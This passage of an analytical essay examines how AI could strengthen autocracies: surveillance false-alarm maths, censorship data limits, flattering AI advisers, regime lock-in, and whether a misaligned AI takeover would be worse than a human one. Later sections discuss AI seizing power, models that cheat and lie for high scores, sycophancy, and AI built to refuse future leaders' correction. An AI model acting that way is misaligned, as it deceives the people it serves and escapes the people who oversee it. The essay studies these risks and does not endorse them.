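The political scientist Minxin Pei is more doubtful. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), he agrees that imported systems improve a regime's surveillance, but argues that China's strength comes from combining technology with the Communist Party's organisation, which other regimes can't buy.

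Russia's experience supports him. The Insider reports that by May 2026 only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI. The FSB security service also commissioned a system called Spider to read the news, pick out opposition figures and forecast protests, but the contractor couldn't make it work.

Simpler uses of AI have worked better for the regimes that tried them. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study reporting that Moscow police used Sfera, the metro's facial-recognition payment system, to find people who had attended earlier protests and arrest them before the next one. Belarus searched footage of its 2020 and 2021 protests and jailed people years after they had marched. After Istanbul's mayor was arrested, Turkey's security services compared street footage with social media profiles and detained about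 2,000 protesters and journalists.

All three governments were looking for people who had already protested. Spider was meant to help forecast who would cause trouble next, which is much harder.

### Ten threats in a million people

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian describe a "calibration dilemma" that regimes face when they use software to predict who is dangerous. The software gives each person a score, and the regime must decide how high a score counts as a threat. If it sets the threshold low, it punishes many innocent people and makes new enemies, but if it sets the threshold high, it misses real opponents.

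Because real threats are rare, even very accurate software raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a city of a million people contains ten real threats, and the software correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It flags all or nearly all of the ten threats, but it also flags about 10,000 other people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat.

In general, if a share p of the population are threats, and the software catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the share of flagged people who are real threats is

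pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

If ten people in a million are real threats, the software has to correctly clear about 99.999% of innocent people before half of the people it flags are real threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see the dilemma in China's response to covid. Health codes on people's phones turned green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to their home. The system was cautious, so it quarantined people by mistake, and they had no workable way to appeal. In October 2022 banners attacking the government appeared on a bridge in Beijing, and in November people in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government abruptly lifted many of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash".

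But mistaken red codes were only part of the problem. Lockdowns also trapped people whose codes were correct, and the economy was suffering. Pei told the China Media Project that the lockdowns relied on phone monitoring and grid workers, and that facial recognition was not very useful because people were indoors. The end of zero-covid is good evidence that digital control can provoke a revolt when it disrupts most people's lives, but weaker evidence about software that searches for a few dissidents.

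The Henan bank protests fit even less well. In 2022, rural banks in the province froze customers' accounts, and local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. If so, the officials knew whom they were stopping, and changing the threshold would not have prevented the abuse. The episode did damage the system in another way, by showing the public that officials could use health codes against people for political reasons.

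Iran's cameras also seem to have failed for reasons other than inaccuracy. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who weren't wearing a headscarf. The Insider reports that the system could send fines and court summonses and block bank accounts without any police involvement, so software could enforce at least small penalties on its own. But many women went on uncovering their hair, even though the cameras could identify them correctly.

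In January 2026, millions of Iranians in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. The regime survived by killing protesters, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Surveillance cameras had not prevented the uprising, and the regime still depended on people who were willing to shoot protesters.

### Would better AI remove the dilemma?

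Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can remove the dilemma. They are right that any system that makes mistakes has to make more of one kind to make fewer of another, but with a better system the increase can be much smaller.

Suppose the scores of innocent people and real threats follow bell curves of equal width. At one threshold, a weak system catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 10% of innocent people. A strong system can catch 99% and wrongly flag 1%, as in the example above. The table shows what happens in the same city when the regime moves the threshold.

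| Innocent people flagged | Threats caught by the weak system, out of ten | Threats caught by the strong system, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6.5 |

A regime with the weak system must choose between missing threats and flagging many innocent people. With the strong one, it can catch six or seven of the ten threats while flagging only ten innocent people. Real scores wouldn't follow the curves so closely at the extremes, and human intentions may be too hard to predict for anyone to build the strong system. But the table shows that software that is "99% accurate" doesn't have to produce 10,000 false alarms.

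Richer data can separate threats from innocent people more clearly. Follow-up checks can help even if the original software doesn't improve. If a second check is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it reduces the 10,000 innocent suspects to 100 and still leaves 9.8 of the ten threats on average. A third such check leaves about one innocent person and 9.7 threats.

China already has people to do such checks. If a grid worker can visit ten suspects a day, 100 workers could visit all 10,000 in two working weeks. A language model could read the suspects' messages even faster. Making the checks independent is harder. A worker who talks to the neighbours may notice what the software missed, but a second program using the same phone records will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. The worker and both programs may all flag an activist's innocent brother as suspicious.

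Police can also start with a smaller group, such as people who have protested before. If 100 out of 1,000 past protesters are planning to protest again, software that is 99% accurate would flag 99 of them and only nine of the other 900. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying known suspects than at searching a whole population, and the arrests in Moscow are consistent with this. But a regime that relies on lists of past protesters will miss newcomers, who make up most of a mass uprising.

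Citizens adapt too, which brings back some of the errors. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and opponents elsewhere leave their phones at home or speak in code. If such tricks made the strong system no better than the weak one, it would catch three of the ten threats instead of nine, with 1,000 false alarms in either case.

The police then adapt. The Chinese company Watrix sells software that recognises people by their walk from up to 50 metres away, even from behind. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports that the camera maker Dahua has offered an alarm for banners. It is unclear who gains more from this contest over time, but hiding also harms the opposition. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) finds that protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia increasingly conceal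 their identities and organise in scattered groups, and that taking part depends more on being able to bear the risk.

A regime may also be able to tolerate false alarms. Pan argues that Chinese officials accept a great many to avoid missing a real opponent, and that backlash depends on how many people suffer. Ten thousand suspects in a city of a million are 1% of the population, while the lockdowns affected nearly everyone. In Xinjiang, the authorities used phone tracking, biometric records and risk scores against the Uyghur minority, and most other Chinese citizens never felt the effects.

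Surveillance can be popular. *Keeping an Eye on the Villain* (Feng, Ma and colleagues) found that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, and that people there were more satisfied with the government. Molly Roberts, Pan's colleague, told Truex that more accurate surveillance might provoke less backlash and so become stronger. The calibration dilemma therefore seems to protect the majority more than it protects minorities and known dissidents, and better AI could weaken the majority's protection too.

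The fear that surveillance creates may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that digital surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and learn how risky disobedience really is. To keep the effect, a regime would have to punish people often enough to make the threat believable, which again takes enforcers or automatic penalties like Iran's.

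### Does the technology favour either side?

The PRIO researchers, Roberts and Pan all reject the idea that AI inherently favours autocrats. Carrozza and colleagues point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has spread. This doesn't contradict Beraja and colleagues, who estimated how much unrest AI prevented, not whether total unrest rose or fell. Unpaid wages and seized land could be creating grievances faster than facial recognition suppresses protests.

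Roberts and Pan compare AI to social media, which helped protesters organise during the Arab Spring and later helped governments control them. They see some ways AI could help citizens too. China's leading developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so users can alter them to remove some of the political restrictions. Roberts suggests that AI could also do some of the work of the civic groups that China has suppressed, such as searching millions of government documents for evidence of corruption.

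These are possibilities, whereas the arrests in Moscow, Minsk and Istanbul have already happened. A technology can be neutral in principle and still help whichever side has the cameras, the identity records and the police. Carrozza and colleagues themselves conclude that AI does more to help than to hinder governments that are becoming more autocratic. Citizens in those countries may still be able to object through courts, newspapers and elections, but a camera network is hard to remove once a government has linked it to the national identity database.

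## Would AI show rulers the truth or feed their errors?

Cameras can identify the people who join a protest, but they show little about how many others sympathised and stayed at home. A ruler needs to know both this and whether his army can fight, but the people around him often have good reasons not to tell him.

A ruler's ignorance becomes more dangerous if AI carries out his orders, because an obedient system implements his mistakes as faithfully as his sound decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a mathematical study of dictatorship, cites the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to industrialise China, which ended in a famine that killed tens of millions. Disasters like this usually require a leader who miscalculates and institutions that prevent better-informed subordinates from stopping him. A ruler who replaces his subordinates with AI also loses those who might have delayed carrying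 out his orders, so it matters more whether the AI can keep him from making the mistake.

### Why rulers hear so little bad news

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Kuran explained why revolutions can surprise nearly everyone. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A government can therefore look completely secure until a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger, and then quickly lose its support. Kuran recalled in an interview with Persuasion that a few weeks before the revolution of February 1917, Lenin told his audience that he would never see it.

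Imagine a town of ten people who all dislike the government. One will protest whatever happens. Two will join once at least two others are protesting. Of the remaining seven, the first needs three others, the next needs four, and so on up to nine. Only one person protests. But if one of the pair becomes slightly braver and needs just one other protester, she joins the first, then a third person joins them, and soon all ten are protesting. The day before, the police would have seen no difference between the two cases. To foresee the uprising, a ruler would have to know what each resident thinks and how many others must be protesting before she joins, which she may not know herself.

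Officials add errors of their own. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When covid appeared in Wuhan, the local authorities did not use it. They punished a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like infection, and they kept reporting "no new cases" until important local political meetings had ended. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes this case alongside Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, in which some officials moved people from villages into city apartments to improve the statistics. When those people fell back into poverty, Xi began to doubt the use of uniform targets.

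Repression can worsen the advice a dictator gets. In the model from *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression makes a dictator safer for now but raises what he stands to lose later. This pushes him further towards loyal but less able subordinates, which makes bad decisions more likely. Even a rational dictator can end up in an information bubble this way.

### How AI could deepen the error

Harari expected machine learning to turn a dictatorship's concentration of information into an advantage. Farrell and colleagues think machine learning is more likely to trap the dictator in his own mistakes.

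Suppose a government trains software on arrest records to find possible dissidents. If the police have mostly arrested members of one minority, the software flags more of them, the police arrest the people it flags, and the new arrests enter the records as evidence that the software was right. The same thing can happen in a democracy, but there the people harmed can complain in public and sometimes win. In an autocracy, the officials who could correct the software often share its bias, and other people are afraid to object. The leader's beliefs also influence what the software looks for and how officials read the results, so the results he sees may reflect his own prejudices.

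Language models can also repeat a government's own opinions back to it. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the original model described China as an autocracy. Fortune (2026) reports that after further training on 64,000 state-scripted articles, the model described China as democratic and used the Communist Party's term "people's democracy". A minister who asked such a model about the country's political health would mostly get the government's own messaging in reply.

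Censored text is hard to avoid when training AI in Chinese. Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopaedia, has more than 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks, has about 1.3 million, according to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024). *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared software trained on each and found that the two associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action.

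In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) admits that the essay *Spirals of Delusion* offered "plausibility claims". He thinks Eddie Yang, the political scientist behind the encyclopaedia comparison, has since found real evidence for a similar argument.

### Censors who run short of examples

Yang studied censorship, which, like good advice, depends on knowing what people think. Censorship software learns from posts that the authorities accept and posts that they reject. Frightened people write few posts that would be rejected, so the more a government represses people, the less its software can learn. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

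To test it, he took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. He scored how politically sensitive they were with a model that came from a Chinese social media company, so the experiment approximated what real censors do. In his summary of the results, Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that the AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. Training on more of the same data made almost no difference, as Farrell explains, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy significantly. (One of Farrell's readers was reminded of an old joke, that after communism conquered the world the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist in order to know what things cost.)

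A hypothetical example helps explain why more data did so little. Suppose one post in 100 would criticise the government if people felt safe, and fear cuts this to one in 10,000. A million posts then contain 100 criticisms instead of 10,000. Collecting ten million posts raises the number to 1,000, but the extra criticisms also come from the few who dare to speak, and probably avoid the same dangerous words. In a crisis, many others start criticising it too, and the software has no examples of how they talk.

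Human censors can fill some of these gaps. In September 2025 an open microphone caught Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Censors can't have seen many posts on that subject before. Yet discussion of "150 years old" rose only briefly on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it, and a joke about immortality that one user sent to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat never arrived. The Hong Kong activist Law (2026), who describes the episode in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, is still fairly hopeful. He points out that people still decide the ambiguous cases, and that a crisis could overwhelm them because there would be so much more to read. Human censors are also expensive. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

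Newer AI probably reduces the problem too. A language model trained on text from around the world has plenty of uncensored dissent in its training data, and adding such data is roughly the remedy that worked in Yang's experiment. Law replies that foreign posts only partly make up for the missing posts, because people in China use slang and coded language that outsiders don't. That seems right, but it suggests that missing data will more often delay a censor at the start of a crisis than stop him.

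A ruler who wants to know what people think has a harder task than his censors, who only have to recognise a complaint after somebody makes it. He needs to know about the complaints that nobody dares to make.

### Reading a country without informants

Molly Roberts, Yang's co-author on the encyclopaedia study, also thinks AI could make rulers better informed. She told Truex that a government that can process information by machine doesn't have to rely as much on humans, whose incentives may differ from its own. Software that read Wuhan's hospital records directly might have alerted Beijing while local officials were still denying the outbreak. Satellite photographs of fields are also much harder for an official to fake than a harvest figure.

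People may reveal in private what they would never post. Someone who praises the government on Weibo might ask a chatbot how to move his savings abroad. A ruler who could read such conversations could learn a lot, at least until users found out and became as careful with the chatbot as they are in public.

But people still handle much of the information before AI processes it. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that local officials may hide incidents when the leadership wants stability and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance. The companies selling the software may also overstate its reliability. Jennifer Pan told Truex that AI might not make it easier to sort through a country's posts, because the same models that could read them are now writing many more of them.

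Autocrats already try to learn what the public thinks while keeping that information from the public. Some run opinion polls that only officials may read, as Farrell notes. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes China's partly open internet as a similar arrangement, in which the central government can monitor what people write but prevents them from using the internet to free themselves. A ruler could do the same with AI by keeping an uncensored model for himself and giving everyone else a censored one.

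The censored model could still mislead the ruler. Roberts has found that DeepSeek gets some things wrong, or won't answer, when she uses it to analyse Chinese legal documents. If officials used a model like that to draft their reports, his uncensored model would be working from incomplete reports.

### When would he believe a warning?

Farrell and colleagues think Putin misjudged Ukrainian morale and his own army's strength when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. A human adviser who sees such a mistake coming may keep quiet to protect his career. An AI system has no career, and a ruler could order it to be blunt. But the engineers who train it may worry about their own careers and not want it to criticise the ruler's favourite project. If they train it on his ratings of its answers, it could learn to flatter him even though he asked for candour.

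Most experiments on flattering AI have involved private citizens and their own affairs. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus discusses a Princeton study, but only raises the possibility that sycophantic AI affects decisions about war. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues give some reason to think it could. In them, a perfect reasoner became sure of false beliefs when her only source of evidence was a sycophantic chatbot, and an isolated dictator is closer to her situation than most chatbot users are.

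The ruler also has to believe the AI when it disagrees with him. Suppose he is considering a war that he thinks he has a 90% chance of winning. Losing would hurt him three times as much as winning would help him, so he should attack only if the chance of winning is above 75%. He consults an AI that he believes is right 80% of the time, whether the war would end in victory or defeat.

- If the AI is honest and predicts defeat, Bayes' rule lowers his estimate to 69%, and he calls off the war.
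- If the AI flatters him by predicting victory, and he takes this as an honest forecast, his estimate rises to 97%.
- If the AI honestly predicts defeat, but he sees a one in three chance that an enemy has rigged it to predict defeat regardless, his estimate falls only to 83%. He attacks anyway.

An AI's candid advice is of little use to a ruler who suspects the system of treason. Human advisers pose the same problem, since a general who opposes a war might be wise or might be plotting with the other side. Better control of AI would reduce this problem, because a ruler who could verify that a system served only him would have less reason to dismiss its warnings. Research that makes AI more reliable for everyone could therefore also make an autocrat better informed.

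A ruler is most likely to want the truth when a mistake would soon hurt him personally. A lost war might do that, but a famine in a distant province may not. Rulers can outlast errors that are ruinous for their people, as China's Communist Party did after the Great Leap Forward, and the party still governs the country.

### What would a superintelligence change?

A superintelligence would probably need far fewer examples to recognise discontent, and it could notice when two ministries' figures conflicted. It might still fail to predict a revolution. In the town of ten, a slight change in one person's courage made the difference between one protester and ten, and nobody can detect a decision she hasn't made yet. But a good adviser could warn the ruler that the town was close to revolt without knowing the day, and the ruler could then deal with the grievance or arrest the first protester.

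Better advice would not improve a ruler's aims. Suppose he orders a controlled superintelligence to end rural poverty by December. If he wants poor people to live better, it won't move them into apartments where they will soon be poor again. If he mainly wants a success to announce, it can produce one more convincingly than any provincial official. In both cases, it does what he intends. If it advised him against a war, and he heard the warning but insisted, it would fight that war too.

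### Elected leaders with the same adviser

Elected leaders also make bad decisions based on bad information. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that voters may not understand policy well and can punish governments for things beyond their control. Democracy's advantage is that it can correct a leader's mistakes even when the leader doesn't want to hear about them. A newspaper can publish figures that a minister would rather ignore, a court can overrule her, and voters can remove her even if she still thinks she was right.

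These checks mostly work after the mistake, and often slowly, as the Pentagon's long delay over the Minab school strike shows. Elections and courts therefore give less protection when a leader acts quickly, secretly and irreversibly.

An elected leader would have much the same problem as an autocrat if AI replaced the officials who might have warned her, she controlled how its developers trained it, and nobody outside her office could see its advice. All of this could happen while elections continued. Journalists and judges could still challenge her, but they might use the same model as the government, or a rival model with similar faults, like those in Spiro's forecasting study. A reporter who asked an AI to check the leader's claims could then get the same wrong answer.

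## Could an AI-backed autocracy last indefinitely?

A ruler who acts on bad advice may lose a war or provoke a revolt, and either can end his rule. So can his own generals or old age. If AI protected a regime from all of these, the result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. A society can also lock in values or beliefs.

### How autocracies have ended

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik traced how 303 autocratic leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

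| What removed the ruler | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

This count leaves out rulers who died naturally or left through an election, a party vote or a hereditary succession. Coups account for about a third of all exits, according to research cited in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. That share has fallen over time. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, reports that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than a tenth in the decade up to 2012. The share who left amid a revolt tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%.

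Removing a ruler often leaves his regime in place. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, power passed to Hosni Mubarak, an officer from the same inner circle, who kept the same basic rules. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found in *New Data Set* that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy.

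How a ruler falls affects whether democracy follows. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, democracy followed 45% of successful revolts but only 10% of successful coups. If AI made revolts hopeless but left coups possible, autocracies could keep changing rulers while their people lost their best route to democracy.

### What AI could do about each ending

A coup needs insiders who command soldiers or officials. If machines that obey only the ruler replace those soldiers and officials, insiders have little power to rebel, apart from any engineers he still depends on. Svolik uses the term "established autocrats" for rulers who have become much more powerful than their allies, and those allies rarely bring them down. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising toppled Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Few rulers become established, because their allies can usually stop them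 while they are still gaining power, but a ruler with machines that obey only him might not have to go through that stage.

Revolts become harder if a regime can watch everyone closely. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman estimate what that surveillance would cost. In 2022, eight advanced chips, which together had roughly the computing power of a human brain, rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, a human-level AI watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost would drop to about $400 in thirty years, and at the fastest, to about $300 in ten. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime could manage with much less surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people building powerful weapons or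 escaping its reach.

Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the rulers in Svolik's count, but the forum post *Stable totalitarianism* lists war among the usual causes of a totalitarian state's fall, along with resistance and failed succession. AI that keeps order at home doesn't remove the danger of war. Forethought's argument for extreme permanence therefore assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, such as a world government. A dictator of one country among many doesn't meet that condition.

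A dictator's death in office rarely ends his regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when dictators left office in other ways (ScienceBlog, *When dictators die, stability reigns*). Regimes built around one man are somewhat more fragile, but a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says they survive his death about 80% of the time. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

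The economist Bryan Caplan nevertheless considers succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China moved towards a market economy after Mao. Both regimes survived, but their new leaders ruled differently. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader summarises Caplan's view as saying that communism collapsed because later Soviet rulers lost their nerve.

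The statistics on dictators' deaths don't contradict him, because they show only whether regimes were still standing a year later, and reform by the elite can take decades. The Soviet regime, for example, outlived Stalin by 38 years.

Caplan believes that free countries demoralise a totalitarian regime's future leaders. The regime could isolate them from foreign influence, but it would then risk falling dangerously behind its rivals. He concludes that the main dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards a world government, which would leave no free countries for comparison.

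### How could a dead ruler stay in charge?

AI might be the technology Caplan feared. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a ruler could store his goals in an AI system that outlives him. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, so its argument doesn't require superintelligence. A written constitution leaves gaps where its writers failed to imagine a situation. An AI that had spent years asking the ruler about difficult cases could decide new ones on his behalf, and other AI systems could carry out its decisions.

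Computers would have to preserve that system for centuries. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of corrupting a given bit (a single 0 or 1) between checks, and the faults are independent, the majority will be wrong about that bit roughly once in 3,400 checks with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in 80 million with nine. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

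Storing an AI accurately doesn't guarantee that it will keep the same goals. An AI that runs a country has to learn, and what it learns could change its goals. Comparing copies won't reveal this if they have all changed in the same way. Forethought suggests starting up an unused copy of the original for important decisions, giving several such copies the facts in different orders, and having copies that know less supervise those that know more. The regime could also ban any idea that kept unsettling the system. In the extreme case, it could halt work on philosophy and technology altogether.

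Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident that goals could be stored and a dominant institution defended, but less certain that AI would stay faithful to the goals. They are especially confident that a civilisation willing to stagnate could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. They claim that this will become feasible, but do not predict that anyone will do it.

An autocracy would also need more than controlled AI to last indefinitely, because controlled AI would obey its next operator too. A successor who wanted reform could change the whole country with one order. To keep his policies in place after his death, a founder would need AI that refused to obey any later leader who wanted a different course. He would have good reason to hesitate before switching it on, because nobody could then correct a mistake in its goals.

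### Could people and AI lock in a belief together?

A softer kind of lock-in can happen without a founder, when people and AI models that keep learning from each other settle on a false belief. Qiu and colleagues call this idea the lock-in hypothesis. In their mathematical model, it happens once mutual trust between the users and the AI crosses a sharp threshold. In simulations run 10% below the threshold, the group's estimates moved towards the truth, but all 15 simulations run 10% above it settled on a false answer.

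They also tried a version in ordinary language. One hundred copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions taken from Reddit, on questions such as whether population decline would be good for the young. In each round, another copy of the model read everyone's opinions and issued a summary, which the simulated people treated as expert advice. This expert had no information about the question beyond the group's opinions and its own training. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

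The simulation shows that the mechanism can work among language models, but they may follow an authority more readily than people do, and no new evidence arrived during the simulation. The data from real ChatGPT users were mixed overall and even weaker at the individual level. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that model updates reduced the variety of ideas, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

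An autocracy can also suppress fact-checkers and other independent sources that might interrupt the loop. If everyone had to use the same state chatbot, the regime could keep outside evidence from both the people and the model. It would have more trouble sustaining beliefs that daily life contradicts. People queuing for food would know there was a shortage, but they couldn't check from experience whether they would live better under a different government.

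### What could still bring the regime down?

Small risks add up over time. A regime that faces five dangers, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year, will last about 20 years on average. AI that removed four of them would raise the average to about 100 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the combined risk from all dangers, including unforeseen ones, would have to stay below about 0.07% a year.

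Foreign rivals are probably the hardest danger to remove. They can attack, and a regime that stopped technological progress to keep its AI stable would fall behind any country that didn't. So the most secure ways to preserve a regime work only once it has no serious rivals left.

The people at the top may also quarrel. Svolik blames much of the violence in autocratic politics on the lack of an independent authority that can enforce a deal between a dictator and his allies. AI might provide one. Forethought speculates that rival groups could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it. But until they finished, each group would have reason to attack first or tamper with the design.

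Technical failure is a risk because many copies of one system can share a flaw. In assessing how the regime could be defended, Forethought is most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single hack might cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. Natural disasters seem less threatening, because AI systems could run on nuclear power even if an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption darkened the sky for years.

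Finally, the ruler might change his mind. Few people may want to build a regime they could never alter, but a ruler could first make his regime secure for a few decades, then extend that period as he became surer of what he wanted. Flattering AI might make him surer without giving him better reasons.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. When he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008), he acknowledged that it was a guess. The estimate predates modern AI, so it is weak evidence about the odds today. His reasoning about rivals is still more relevant, and it suggests that a permanent autocracy in one country is much less likely than a long-lived one.

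### Would a misaligned AI be a worse ruler?

If developers fail to control superintelligence, a misaligned AI could seize power for itself and might hold it just as long. Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, though he calls his essay, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note.

Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely. People who seize power are also likely to be worse than the average person. They may be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. A human ruler could also make huge mistakes, although taking an AI's advice could prevent many of them.

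The best reply is that an AI that seized power would not be a typical AI either. The takeover would suggest that its training had failed badly, and nobody knows how strange its aims might be. A human dictator probably values happiness and friendship, at least for himself and people he likes. Once he was secure and enormously rich, he might have less reason to hurt anyone.

This reply can work even if AI systems have better values than humans on average. In an invented example where higher scores mean better values, humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and only those scoring below 30 try to take over. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the humans who try will average about 26 and the AI systems that try will average about 14, because the AI systems' values vary more.

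Davidson answers that an AI takeover depends less on how good the AI's aims are than on whether it respects laws and human authority. Training might give it mostly decent aims but fail to teach it that respect. But he concedes that future models may learn mainly from automated tasks that reward getting work done, which could leave them with drives that produce little of value to humans.

This concession now looks more important, because his case starts from how kind and honest the models of early 2025 seemed, and Christiano has since argued that training increasingly produces models that cheat and lie to get high scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had earlier considered the question and judged a human takeover probably better on average. The answer depends partly on which outcome one fears most. An AI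 with alien aims seems more likely to produce a future without anything people value, while a human seems more likely to inflict suffering on purpose.

### Does it matter how many people hold power?

A small group of rulers may include nobody with good values, or nobody willing to question their own values. A larger and more varied group is more likely to include such people. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would use power to find out what is truly good and then pursue it, and that one in a million would destroy everything if they could. The table gives the chances that a group of rulers would include each kind of person if the rulers were a random sample of humanity.

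| People sharing power | At least one person seeking the good | No destroyer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 37% |

The numbers are only illustrative. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a million people sharing power could watch for a destroyer and stop him. The first column of probabilities may be too optimistic, because one well-meaning person among 10,000 can do a lot only if the others leave him enough resources. They might do so if they cared mainly about their own comfort.

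Moral diversity also allows people to trade. Suppose each ruler values a dollar spent on some common good, such as protecting wildlife, as much as one cent spent on himself. Alone, none of them would pay for it. If 1,000 rulers agree to contribute a dollar each, each gets something he values at $10. With only 50 rulers, each would get 50 cents' worth for his dollar, so the deal would fail.

Diversity has drawbacks, since people with different values can fight or fail to agree. A large group of rulers can also lack diversity. A group that seized power together would probably share a background and many opinions, so 25 colleagues from one AI company might have much less varied views than 25 strangers, especially if they all asked the same model for advice.

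## Can power over AI be divided without losing control of it?

The more people share power, the more likely it is that some of them have good values, but sharing the AI itself can be dangerous. If one well-guarded laboratory had the only superintelligence, thieves would have a single target and the developers would have no rival to race, but nobody could match the power of whoever ran the laboratory. If twenty laboratories had one each, no leader would be so much more powerful than the others. But a thief would need to find only one laboratory with poor security, and a single careless team could lose control of its system.

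### One project or several?

A central project would probably make AI easier to control. Developers who aren't racing can hold back a model that misbehaves. A government can put its best security staff at one site, inspectors have one set of training records to read, and criminals have fewer employees to bribe. Competition with China also makes a national project more appealing. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wants the US to stay ahead of China without letting AI concentrate too much power in companies or the state. GZERO Media describes striking this balance as one of the hardest parts of the race.

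If several projects develop AI, they can expose and resist each other. An engineer who objects to an order can leave for a competitor, and a parliament that doubts one company's account can ask another. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups.

An example with invented numbers shows when rivals help. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of losing its AI to theft or escape, and a 10% chance of having a leader who would try to seize power. Suppose also that half of such attempts succeed when there are no rivals.

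| | An AI is stolen or escapes | Somebody seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 5% |
| Five projects, where nine in ten attempts fail | 23% | 4.9% |
| Five projects, where 49 in 50 attempts fail | 23% | 1.0% |

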